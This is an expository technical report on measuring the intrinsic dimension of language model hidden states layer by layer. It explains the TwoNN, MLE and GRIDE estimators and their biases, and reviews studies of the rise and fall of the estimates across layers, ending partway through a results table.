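# Intrinsic dimension of language model representations across layers

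## Hidden states, layers and intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations is the number of independent variables needed to describe the vectors that the model computes from texts. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The text passes through a few dozen stages, called layers, and each layer represents it as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers collect a layer's vectors for thousands of texts, treat each vector as a point in space, and estimate how many independent ways the points vary. The estimates are usually in the tens, although each vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. They also change from layer to layer, most often rising and then falling, and researchers disagree about what the rise and fall mean.

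### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector from a fixed table, the token's embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a running sum. Each token has its own vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes that vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. If h_ℓ is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are what the two parts add, then

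h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

The vector h_ℓ is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the first ℓ layers have added, and information stays in the sum until a later layer subtracts it. After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, every hidden state in a model has the same number of coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) points out that this makes layers easier to compare. In many image-recognition networks, the width changes between layers, so a change in intrinsic dimension might simply follow the width, which cannot happen in a transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives another reason to treat the layers as comparable.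 When researchers apply the final scoring step to hidden states from the middle of a model, the predictions improve step by step with depth, which suggests that the layers all work in one shared space.

Studies measure intrinsic dimension on different vectors. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, use the residual stream after a layer's attention and MLP blocks have both added their output. Joshi and colleagues measured that vector and also the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. Intrinsic dimension showed a clear hump across the layers for the MLP outputs and a more gradual curve for the residual stream, so two studies of the same model can disagree just because they measured different vectors.

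### One hidden state for a whole text

A text of 20 tokens has 20 hidden states at every layer. To compare texts, researchers need one point per text, and most of them use the hidden state of the final token. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's hidden state can draw on the entire text. It is also the only one the model uses to predict what comes next. Cheng and colleagues give both reasons for choosing it.

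In a strict sense, that one vector preserves all of the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token hidden states. The proof uses the squared distance between the two hidden states, which is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The first case is ruled out because it is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initialisation therefore avoids the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent never moves the weights into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Weights set by hand can still produce identical states, for instance if two tokens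 are given the same embedding.

The theorem guarantees that the vectors differ, but the difference may be very small, and later layers may not be able to use it. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt, but it needs the hidden states at all positions of a layer. They left efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. The theorem also doesn't determine dimension, since a million distinct points can all lie on a single curve.

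A last-token cloud contains one vector per text, the hidden state of the text's last token. Cheng and colleagues cut 20-token sequences from books, encyclopedia articles and web text, without regard to where sentences end, and ran them through five models of roughly 7 to 8 billion weights. They computed a cloud at every layer, each with 10,000 points. When they repeated part of the work with 128-token sequences, the results were very similar. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, instead represented each sequence by the average of its token vectors. Some researchers study the hidden states of all the tokens in a single text, which form a within-prompt cloud. There is no reason to expect these three kinds of cloud to have the same intrinsic dimension.

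### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

Locating a point in a room takes three coordinates. If the point is on a thin, curved wire whose shape is known, its distance along the wire from one end is enough. The wire has an intrinsic dimension (ID) of one, while the ambient dimension is three. Bending the wire doesn't change its ID. A crumpled sheet of paper in the same room has an ID of two.

A wire and a sheet are both manifolds, shapes that look like ordinary flat space in any small enough piece. According to the manifold hypothesis, data with very many coordinates, such as images or text, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that many researchers credit this property with part of the success of deep learning, and that whether the hypothesis is valid is still debated.

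*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width, which requires keeping count of the characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve. The curve is one-dimensional, because the count is a single variable, but it took six linear directions to capture 95% of the variance among the averages. When the researchers shifted the hidden state to the place on the curve for a different count, the model's line breaking changed accordingly. They explain the twisting as a compromise between 150 separate directions, which would waste space, and a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

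The example also shows why a linear method such as principal component analysis, which counts the straight directions along which data vary, can give a higher number than the ID. This case is simple because the researchers knew which variable to look for. A last-token cloud of assorted texts, however, depends on many unidentified variables, and an ID estimate gives only their number.

A precise definition starts from how fast the neighbourhood of a point fills up. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the share of the cloud that lies within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer identify as the quantity that the common estimators aim at, is

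d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

The share grows like the radius r raised to the power of the dimension d. Doubling the radius doubles the share on a wire, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions.

That last figure causes many of the later problems with estimating ID. The definition concerns infinitely small distances, but researchers have a finite sample. If the growth rule held throughout an evenly filled 20-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points, a ball around one point would contain the entire sample once its radius was about 60% larger than the distance to that point's nearest neighbour, so even the nearest neighbours are not close. This report therefore distinguishes the true ID of a cloud from the ID estimate, which is the number an estimator returns from a sample. The estimators all use distances between neighbouring points, and their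 estimates can be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues obtained estimates on the order of ten for all five of their models, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for six smaller models with between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. The highest estimate in each was about 19 to 22, which is 1 to 3% of the ambient dimension, and it hardly changed as the ambient dimension grew. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) likewise puts the estimates orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension in models with more than 3,500 coordinates. These numbers are commonly taken to mean that the cloud occupies far fewer dimensions than the space around it, but how many fewer is less certain. Schulte and Rügamer tested two common estimators on manifolds of known dimension,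 and both underestimated it by a margin that grew drastically as the true dimension rose, so an estimate of 20 is better read as "at least 20".

### The intrinsic dimension of parameters

A second quantity has the same name and concerns a model's weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers it takes to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train an existing model further for a particular task. They froze the original weights θ₀ and allowed changes only of the form

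θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where z is a short list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. They then searched for the smallest d that gives 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, 207 numbers were enough for a task of recognising paraphrases. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608.

The method gives one number for each pair of model and task, rather than one for each layer. It does not use the model's hidden states, and changing the task changes the number even if those states stay the same.

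The shared name still causes confusion. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on school mathematics problems with 14 styles of worked solution. For each style, they looked for the fewest trainable parameters the model needed to reach a set training accuracy. Solutions written as a program for a computer to run needed about 1.5 million, while answers with no reasoning needed more than 5 billion. Styles that needed fewer parameters also tended to give better performance on test problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The result concerns how much a model has to change to learn from an explanation. It does not show whether good reasoning raises or lowers the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states.

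The two quantities may still be related. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ID of a model's representations of a dataset correlated with how easily the model could be fine-tuned on it, but this correlation does not make the two quantities interchangeable.

### Why dimension suggests understanding

The idea linking dimension to understanding predates these measurements and comes from philosophy. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it and be able to generate the details when needed. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers the plan of the proof and a few rules, and rebuilds the rest.

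Beckmann and Queloz apply a related view to language models. They say a model has something like a concept when one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing, and something like a grasp of principle when a compact mechanism replaces memorised facts. They cite "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones, typically as the shortest description of the network gets shorter.

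Description length and intrinsic dimension (ID) are different quantities. A wire winding past every corner of a room has dimension one, even if its shape takes pages to specify. A system that has grasped a domain might describe many cases with few variables, which could give its hidden states a low ID, but a low ID alone does not show that the description is short. When Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted intrinsic dimension as a description length, they meant the intrinsic dimension of parameters, where 200 numbers are a short description.

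### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether abstraction and transfer belong to the high-dimensional or the low-dimensional layers. If low dimension were a sign that a system had found the few variables that matter, abstract content should appear in the layers where the ID estimate is low. Valeriani and colleagues found it there in transformers for protein sequences and for images. The class of an image, or the distant kinship of two proteins, was easiest to recover after the ID estimates had peaked early and dropped again. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse in language models. The layers around the peak were the first to do well on tests of grammar and meaning, and the first whose hidden states were useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The two studies share authors and a general method, but they differ in the kind of data, in how they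 reduced a sequence to one point, and in how they tested for content.

The second is about the curve itself. Cheng and colleagues take the peak as a sign of learned linguistic processing, because it shrinks markedly when the input is shuffled text and does not appear in untrained models. Schulte and Rügamer reply with a proof that the true ID cannot increase from one layer to the next in networks built from the usual components. Since the estimates do increase, they argue that the estimates do not track the ID and that the curve reflects how evenly the variance of the hidden states spreads over linear directions. The choice of texts may also affect the curve, as may a handful of hidden states with extremely large values, usually on the first token. The proof and the shuffled-text result could both hold, because the curve could respond to something the model has learned without measuring dimension.

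## How the dimension is estimated from distances between neighbours

Most intrinsic dimension (ID) estimates for language models come from MLE, TwoNN or GRIDE. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d. All three estimators use this rule, which comes from the definition of ID, but they differ in which neighbours they use.

### From counts to ratios

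Suppose a cloud of n points has density ρ around a point x, and r_k is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Then, roughly,

k / n ≈ ρ ω_d r_k^d

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A researcher knows k and n and can measure r_k, but knows neither the density nor the dimension, and one equation cannot settle both. Dividing the equation for one neighbour, number k₂, by the equation for a nearer one, number k₁, removes the density:

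k₂ / k₁ ≈ (r_k₂ / r_k₁)^d

If doubling the number of points means going 41% farther out, d is 2. If it means going only 3.5% farther, d is 20.

Around any single point the distances are too erratic for this to work, so an estimator also needs to know how the ratios vary by chance. Take the distance r₂ from x to its second-nearest neighbour. Exactly one point lies closer. If the density is constant inside the ball of radius r₂, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, and the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, m^(−d). With μ = r₂/r₁, this means

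P(μ > m) = m^(−d), for any m of at least 1

This formula does not contain the density. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derived the same formula from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours and built TwoNN on it. The density has to be roughly constant only out to each point's second neighbour, so the points can be dense in one region and sparse in another.

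It follows from the formula that log μ averages 1/d. Turning that around gives the estimate:

d̂ = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_n)

Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension by fitting a line. They ranked the ratios, let F(μ) be the share of ratios no larger than μ, and plotted −log(1 − F(μ)) against log μ. The estimate is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They left out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points can tilt the line.

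### A worked example

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.01, 1.10 and 1.07. Their natural logarithms are 0.020, 0.049, 0.010, 0.095 and 0.068, with a mean of about 0.048. One divided by that mean is 20.7, so the TwoNN estimate is about 21.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the result depends on details of the method that should not matter. In *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) replace n with n − 1 in the formula to remove a bias, which lowers the estimate to 16.6. The line fit without the largest ratio gives about 22. With 10,000 points, these differences nearly vanish. The random error of TwoNN is then about 1% of the true ID, according to the variance formula of Denti and colleagues, provided that the ratios at different points are independent. At the cloud sizes used in language-model studies,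 random error is therefore a small concern compared with errors that shift all the ratios in the same direction.

Even small errors in these distances can change the estimate considerably. Setting m^(−d) to one half gives the median of μ, the ratio of a point's distance to its second neighbour to its distance to its first. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the resulting formula, in which d is log 2 divided by the logarithm of the median μ. When d is 20, the median ratio is 1.035, so half of all points have a second neighbour less than 3.5% farther away than the first. A distortion that narrows this median gap to 2.5% raises the estimate to 28, and one that widens it to 4.5% lowers the estimate to below 16.

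### Using more neighbours: MLE and GRIDE

The oldest of the three estimators dates from 2004 and uses more distances. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, took the k nearest neighbours of a point x, at distances T₁(x) up to T_k(x). The reasoning is the same as before. If the density is constant as far out as the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 nearer points scatter evenly through the ball, and the logarithm of T_k/T_j averages 1/d. The estimate at x is therefore

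d̂_k(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1), summing over j = 1, …, k − 1

Levina and Bickel averaged these local estimates over all points, and then over values of k from 10 to 20. MacKay and Ghahramani later corrected this by averaging the inverses of the local estimates and inverting the result, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*. The difference is large at small k. With k = 2, the five ratios above give local estimates between 10 and 100, and their plain average is 39, mostly because of the one point whose ratio is 1.01. The corrected MLE gives 20.7, the same as TwoNN, because the two formulas are identical at k = 2.

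GRIDE, the estimator that Denti and colleagues introduced, goes back to a single ratio per point but allows more distant neighbours. In the form that language-model studies use, μ is the distance to the 2k-th neighbour divided by the distance to the k-th. Its probability density is

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1) ], for μ > 1

where B is the Beta function, which here only makes the total probability equal one. No formula gives d directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. The search is easy, since the function has only one maximum. For k = 1 the density reduces to the one behind TwoNN. The median ratio is 2^(1/d) whatever k is, but the ratios bunch more tightly around it as k grows. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the density for IDs of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the curves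 overlap less and less as k rises from 1 to 256. A larger k thus separates the candidate dimensions better for the same number of points.

GRIDE assumes a constant density out to the 2k-th neighbour, and Denti and colleagues state that using more distant neighbours requires stronger assumptions. Some descriptions of GRIDE get this backwards. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), for example, presents it as relaxing the local uniformity assumptions of TwoNN and MLE. All three estimators also treat the ratios at different points as independent, although nearby points share neighbours. GRIDE's advantage over an MLE of the same reach is that it uses only two distances from each point, which reduces this sharing.

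### Neighbourhood scale and the plateau

The number of neighbours used, k, sets the scale at which the dimension is estimated, and a cloud of points can have different dimensions at different scales. Levina and Bickel give the example of a line with noise around it, which is one-dimensional from afar and two-dimensional up close. The number of points matters in the same way. When they squeezed a five-dimensional cloud until it was nearly a line, 100 points looked like a line, while 2,000 filled out the space around it.

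When k, the number of neighbours used, is small, the nearest neighbours may be closer than the width of the noise, in which case the estimate includes the directions of the noise. When k is large, the neighbourhood covers bends in the manifold and regions of different density. Researchers therefore compute the estimate for many values of k and look for a plateau, a range over which it hardly changes.

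Facco and colleagues changed the scale by taking subsamples of the data, which leaves neighbouring points farther apart. They scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2, and larger ones gave higher estimates. On images of handwritten 2s, they found a plateau at 13.4 for samples of 300 to 500 images and a higher estimate for the full set of 1,032. They interpret the plateau value as the number of "soft" directions, those along which the data vary appreciably.

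Denti and colleagues developed GRIDE because thinning discards most of the data. They generated 5,000 points along a noisy spiral, whose true ID is 1 ignoring the noise. TwoNN estimated 2.99 from all the points and 1.7 after they were thinned to five, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4. GRIDE used all the points and estimated 3.0 with the 2nd and 4th neighbours, 2.7 with the 100th and 200th, 1.6 with the 250th and 500th, and 1.0 with the 750th and 1,500th.

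The spiral is an easy test, however, because it is one-dimensional and large neighbourhoods bias the estimates towards 1. Denti and colleagues also tried cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions, and the estimates fell towards 1 in every case as the neighbourhoods grew to include the whole sample.

Studies of language models choose the scale in different ways. Cheng and colleagues varied k separately for each model, text collection and layer, picked a value on the plateau by eye, and report that their estimates were robust to the choice. Schulte and Rügamer averaged six GRIDE estimates, with k ranging from 1 to 32. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that adapts the scale to the data.

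A plateau is weaker evidence in high dimensions than in low ones, whatever the procedure. By the growth rule, the 32nd neighbour on a flat sheet is about 5.7 times as far away as the first, so an estimate that stays constant from k = 1 to k = 32 does so over a wide range of distances. In 20 dimensions, the 32nd neighbour is only 19% farther away than the first. An estimate can stay constant simply because this range is so short, and noise that affects the nearest neighbour will affect the 32nd almost as much.

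### What pushes estimates down

An estimator can be tested on shapes whose dimension is known. Levina and Bickel drew 1,000 points from spheres of up to 30 dimensions and compared the MLE with two other methods. All three underestimated the dimension, and by more as it rose. Levina and Bickel note that the difficulty depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates. For language models, estimating the ID is therefore no harder when hidden states have 4,096 coordinates than when they have 768, if the clouds have the same ID.

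Binnie and colleagues found the same underestimation in their own tests, and give the two usual explanations. One is the edge of the cloud. The share of a ball's volume that lies within 90% of its radius is 0.9^d, which is 81% for a disc but only 12% in 20 dimensions. In a high-dimensional ball, then, nearly every point is near the edge. Part of the neighbourhood of such a point lies outside the cloud and is empty, so the count of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d, as it would in a lower dimension. (Facco and colleagues report the opposite for TwoNN, which in their tests came out too high on Gaussian clouds and on cubes with sharp edges.)

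The other explanation is a shortage of points. The estimators need several neighbours within a region small enough to be flat and evenly filled, and the number of points required grows exponentially with the dimension. Levina and Bickel thought this was the bigger problem, because removing the points near the edge hardly improved their estimates. In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) call all existing estimators unreliable when the neighbourhoods contain too few points.

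More recent estimators reduce the bias on some shapes. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) introduces L2N2, which recovers the dimension of spheres where TwoNN and GRIDE both systematically underestimate it. But Binnie and colleagues often found overestimates on point clouds drawn from the set of rotations of an n-dimensional space, and they warn against generalising from the standard test shapes.

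Outliers can also lower an estimate. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with heavy tails, in which a few points lie very far from the rest. An isolated point's second neighbour can be much farther away than its first, which gives the kind of large ratio expected in low dimensions. Fitting the line to all the ratios gave an estimate of 6, while leaving out the largest 10% gave 22. The formula that divides n by the sum of the logarithms does not exclude the largest ratios.

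### What pushes estimates up

Noise raises the estimates. For the noisy spiral, TwoNN gave an estimate of almost three dimensions, although the spiral itself is one-dimensional. The noise could add at most two dimensions because the spiral lies in three-dimensional space. The error can be larger when the data have more coordinates.

Even a little noise can change which points are nearest neighbours. Suppose that 500 points lie around a circle of radius 1 in a space with 32 coordinates, and that every coordinate also carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Neighbouring points on the circle are about 0.013 apart, but the noise across all 32 coordinates moves each point by about 0.28, roughly 20 times that spacing. Which point is nearest to which then depends almost entirely on the noise.

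Depending on the question, a high estimate for such a cloud may not be a mistake. Noise in every coordinate fills all the ambient dimensions, if only thinly, so at the smallest scales the true ID of the noisy circle is 32. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, in which all the methods gave higher estimates as the noise increased, calls the estimation of ID from noisy data "to some extent an ill-defined problem" for this reason. The problem is worse for hidden states because they have no measurement error. Apart from rounding, the same text always gives the same vector, so "noise" can only mean small variations that the researcher considers unimportant, and the distances between the points don't show which variations those are.

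An estimate can also be too high because the points are too regular. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix, without noise. A helix is a curve, so the true ID is 1. But a point on it has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so μ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the TwoNN estimate goes to infinity. The MLE failed as well. Both estimators are derived by assuming that the points fall independently and at random, which evenly spaced points do not.

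Mordacq and colleagues got the correct dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points. Its total length grows like n^((d−1)/d) with the number of points n. Along a curve, the length soon stops growing, however evenly the points are spaced, which gives d = 1. Randomly chosen texts are unlikely to produce hidden states as regular as this helix, but any tendency for points to be spaced apart has a milder form of the same effect, because it brings the ratios closer to 1. Mordacq and colleagues raise the issue for image models, whose training can make the points depend on one another.

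### Shapes that bend unevenly

Spheres are also easy test cases because they curve equally in all directions. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2026) introduces a benchmark of shapes that curve more in some directions than in others. One of them represents the set of all planes through the origin of a higher-dimensional space. Like a sphere, each shape looks the same from every point on it, and the data points cover it with constant density, so neither edges nor uneven density can explain an error.

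Das and colleagues tried six estimators, and TwoNN did best, with an average error of 11.5% of the true dimension. The MLE had an average error of 19%, and an older method that counts the pairs of points within a given distance had one of 75%. The averages are of the size of the error, whether the estimate was too high or too low. On four of the five types of shape, the estimators generally did worse than on spheres with the same intrinsic and ambient dimensions and the same number of points. They left GRIDE for future work.

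Das and colleagues suggest that the cause is the choice of neighbours. The estimators measure straight-line distances, which are shorter than distances along a curved surface. If the surface bends unevenly, the difference varies with direction, so some of the nearest points in space are not the nearest on the surface. They say they have not proved that this is the cause, and they could not explain why one of their five types of shape caused no extra trouble.

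The result matters for the ID profile even without a settled explanation. An estimator that was always 20% too low would still give a curve of the right shape across the layers. Schulte and Rügamer point out that comparing layers requires the error to be constant in this way. In HomID, the error changed with the shape of the cloud although the true ID and the number of points stayed the same. Each layer of a language model reshapes the cloud, so the estimate could rise or fall from one layer to the next with no change in the true ID. This problem is separate from Schulte and Rügamer's proof about the true ID.

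### Why agreement between the three is weak confirmation

Studies of language models often support an estimate by showing that a second estimator agrees. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* uses TwoNN and MLE and describes them as complementary. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* justifies using GRIDE partly by GRIDE's high correlation with TwoNN and MLE.

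The formulas suggest that this agreement is weak evidence that the estimated dimension is correct. TwoNN is GRIDE with k = 1, and it is also the corrected MLE with k = 2. All three estimate the dimension from ratios of neighbour distances, assuming that points fall independently and with constant density within a neighbourhood. Noise, edges or regular spacing that distort these distances therefore affect all three. The benchmarks support this, since TwoNN and GRIDE were both too low on the same spheres, and TwoNN and MLE both failed on the helix. Agreement does show that the result is not a programming error and does not depend on one particular k.

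A better check would use other information about the neighbours, such as the angles between them. The directions from a point to its neighbours come closer to right angles with one another as the dimension rises, so the angles can be used to estimate d separately. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) calibrates a distance estimate and an angle estimate separately and examines when the two agree. Noise affects both estimates, because it scatters the directions as well as the distances. But the angles do not depend on how the density changes with distance from the point, so an uneven density should affect the two estimates differently.

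Comparisons between estimators have given mixed results. Denti and colleagues compared GRIDE and TwoNN with DANCo, which uses angles as well as distances. The three estimates were close on recordings of spoken letters, pictures of faces and handwritten digits. On a heavy-tailed point cloud from Facco and colleagues, with a true dimension of 20, DANCo gave about 13 and TwoNN about 22.

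## The rise and fall across layers

A model's ID profile plots its estimated ID against layer depth. For most language models, the profile rises and then falls. Researchers first saw this shape in image classifiers, and those experiments already included some of the controls that language-model studies now use.

### The hump in image networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension of each category and averaged the results. In the 13 networks from the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell, often to about ten at the output. The rise was weaker in AlexNet,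 the older network that made up the 14. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound, so the true peaks may be higher.

The hump did not simply follow the width of the layers. In one VGG network, the estimated intrinsic dimension was still rising after the layers had begun to narrow, and the same network with random weights gave a nearly flat curve. By contrast, a linear measure, the number of principal components that cover 90% of the variance, gave a curve of much the same shape before and after training.

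In another control, Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits, so there was nothing general to learn. They trained a small network until it had memorised every label. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose through the second half of the layers, whereas it fell when the labels were correct.

With the correct labels, this small network had no initial rise either. The researchers then brightened each image by a random amount, large enough that the images differed mainly in brightness. This lowered the estimate for the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly, but its profile had a hump. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the first layers remove large but irrelevant variation, which lets the remaining directions affect the estimate. The experiment also means that a hump depends partly on how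 low the curve starts, and so on the data.

The fall in intrinsic dimension seemed to matter for performance. Across the 14 networks, those with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94).

### Early work on language models

The first results for language were about low intrinsic dimension, not its rise and fall across layers. In models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, most hidden states point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found separate clusters and low-dimensional manifolds inside this cone. Two years later, a study of proteins and images by Valeriani and colleagues included a preliminary curve of intrinsic dimension across layers for one language model on one dataset.

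Cheng and colleagues give the fullest account of the profile in language models. They studied OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which each have 32 layers, using 20-token sequences from BookCorpus (novels), WikiText (encyclopedia articles) and the Pile (a mixture that includes web pages, code and research papers). They took five separate samples of 10,000 sequences from each collection, so each value on the main curves averages 15 GRIDE estimates.

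They used the same neighbourhood scale k, between 16 and 128, for every layer of a given model and collection, so a change of scale between layers cannot have produced the hump.

In four of the models, the ID peak starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. Under the convention used here, the peak ends at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, where the curve stops bending downwards, and begins where the rising curve reaches the same height. A different convention would give a wider or narrower peak around the same maximum.

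Cheng and colleagues do not explain why OPT is late. One difference is that OPT adds a vector for each token's position to the embedding, while the other four models handle position inside attention. With only one such model, there is no way to tell whether this matters.

All five models also have a second peak near the end of the network. It is lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two are equally high. Cheng and colleagues did not explain this second peak.

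The curve had the same basic shape for all three text collections, and the peak began at nearly the same layer in each, but its height differed. BookCorpus gave lower estimates than the other two collections in every model. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because its lower-cased novels are less like the models' training data.

Intrinsic dimension followed a similar curve across layers in two more Pythia models, with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, measured on WikiText. The peak was higher in larger models, but it did not grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. Most of the increase came between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

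### Shuffled text and partly trained models

The architecture alone could in principle produce a hump, regardless of the text or what the model has learned. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they shuffled the tokens of each collection and cut the result into new 20-token sequences. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs, so the final tokens of the sequences are about as varied as before, and any change in the cloud has to come from the tokens that precede them. The high peak disappeared, and the estimates stayed low at every layer. This is surprising in one respect, because 20 unrelated words can combine in more ways than 20 words of English. If the last hidden state simply recorded the words before it, shuffling should have raised the estimate.

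The neighbourhood scale, k, differed between the two sets of curves in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. It was larger for the shuffled text in six and smaller in six. Since the differences go both ways, they are unlikely to explain a drop that appears in all the models.

The control cannot show which property of ordinary text the peak requires. It shuffled words across whole collections, so each sequence contained words from unrelated documents and lost its grammar, meaning and topic together. Shuffling the words within each sequence would have destroyed the grammar but kept the topic.

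In the second test, Cheng and colleagues followed the profile through training, using copies of Pythia that its developers had saved at different stages and published. They measured several, including those from steps 512, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 and the finished model at step 143,000. The estimates rose in all layers as training went on, and the curve became more sharply peaked. For two of the three collections, they used a k of 4 at step 512 and 32 or 64 at later steps. Smaller neighbourhoods tend to give higher estimates, so this choice should, if anything, have hidden some of the growth.

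The conclusion that untrained models lack the peak has narrower support than the shuffling result, because the evidence comes from one model family and the earliest checkpoint with a listed k had already trained for 512 steps. However, 512 steps is less than half a percent of the training, and Ansuini and colleagues found a flat curve in an image network with random weights, which is consistent with this conclusion.

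### Replications in 2026

Three papers from 2026 report profiles for other models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* is the closest to the original paper and shares two of its authors. It mainly studies particular sentence structures, but first measures six models on ordinary WikiText passages. The models, which have 7 to 14 billion weights, are Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Like the original, it uses last-token clouds of 10,000 points in five separate samples, but its passages are 100 words long and its estimator is TwoNN.

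Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models. This was a new result for Gemma, Qwen and the newer OLMo. In the other models, the previously reported peak remained despite a different estimator and a fivefold increase in length.

The second peak was less consistent, appearing in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen but not in the other three models. Cheng and colleagues had found a second peak in two of those three, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The weights had not changed, so the disagreement must come from the passages, the estimator or the judgement of what counts as a peak. Neither paper includes a threshold for how large a late bump must be to count.

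*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* covers smaller models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and uses a different kind of cloud. Instead of one point per text, it pools the hidden states of every token in randomly chosen WikiText passages, about 1,800 vectors per layer. The estimates rise to a peak in the middle layers of all six models and fall towards the end. (The paper calls this shape an "hourglass", which is misleading for a curve that is highest in the middle.)

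| Model | Layers | Ambient dimension | Highest TwoNN estimate | Highest MLE estimate | MLE estimate at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
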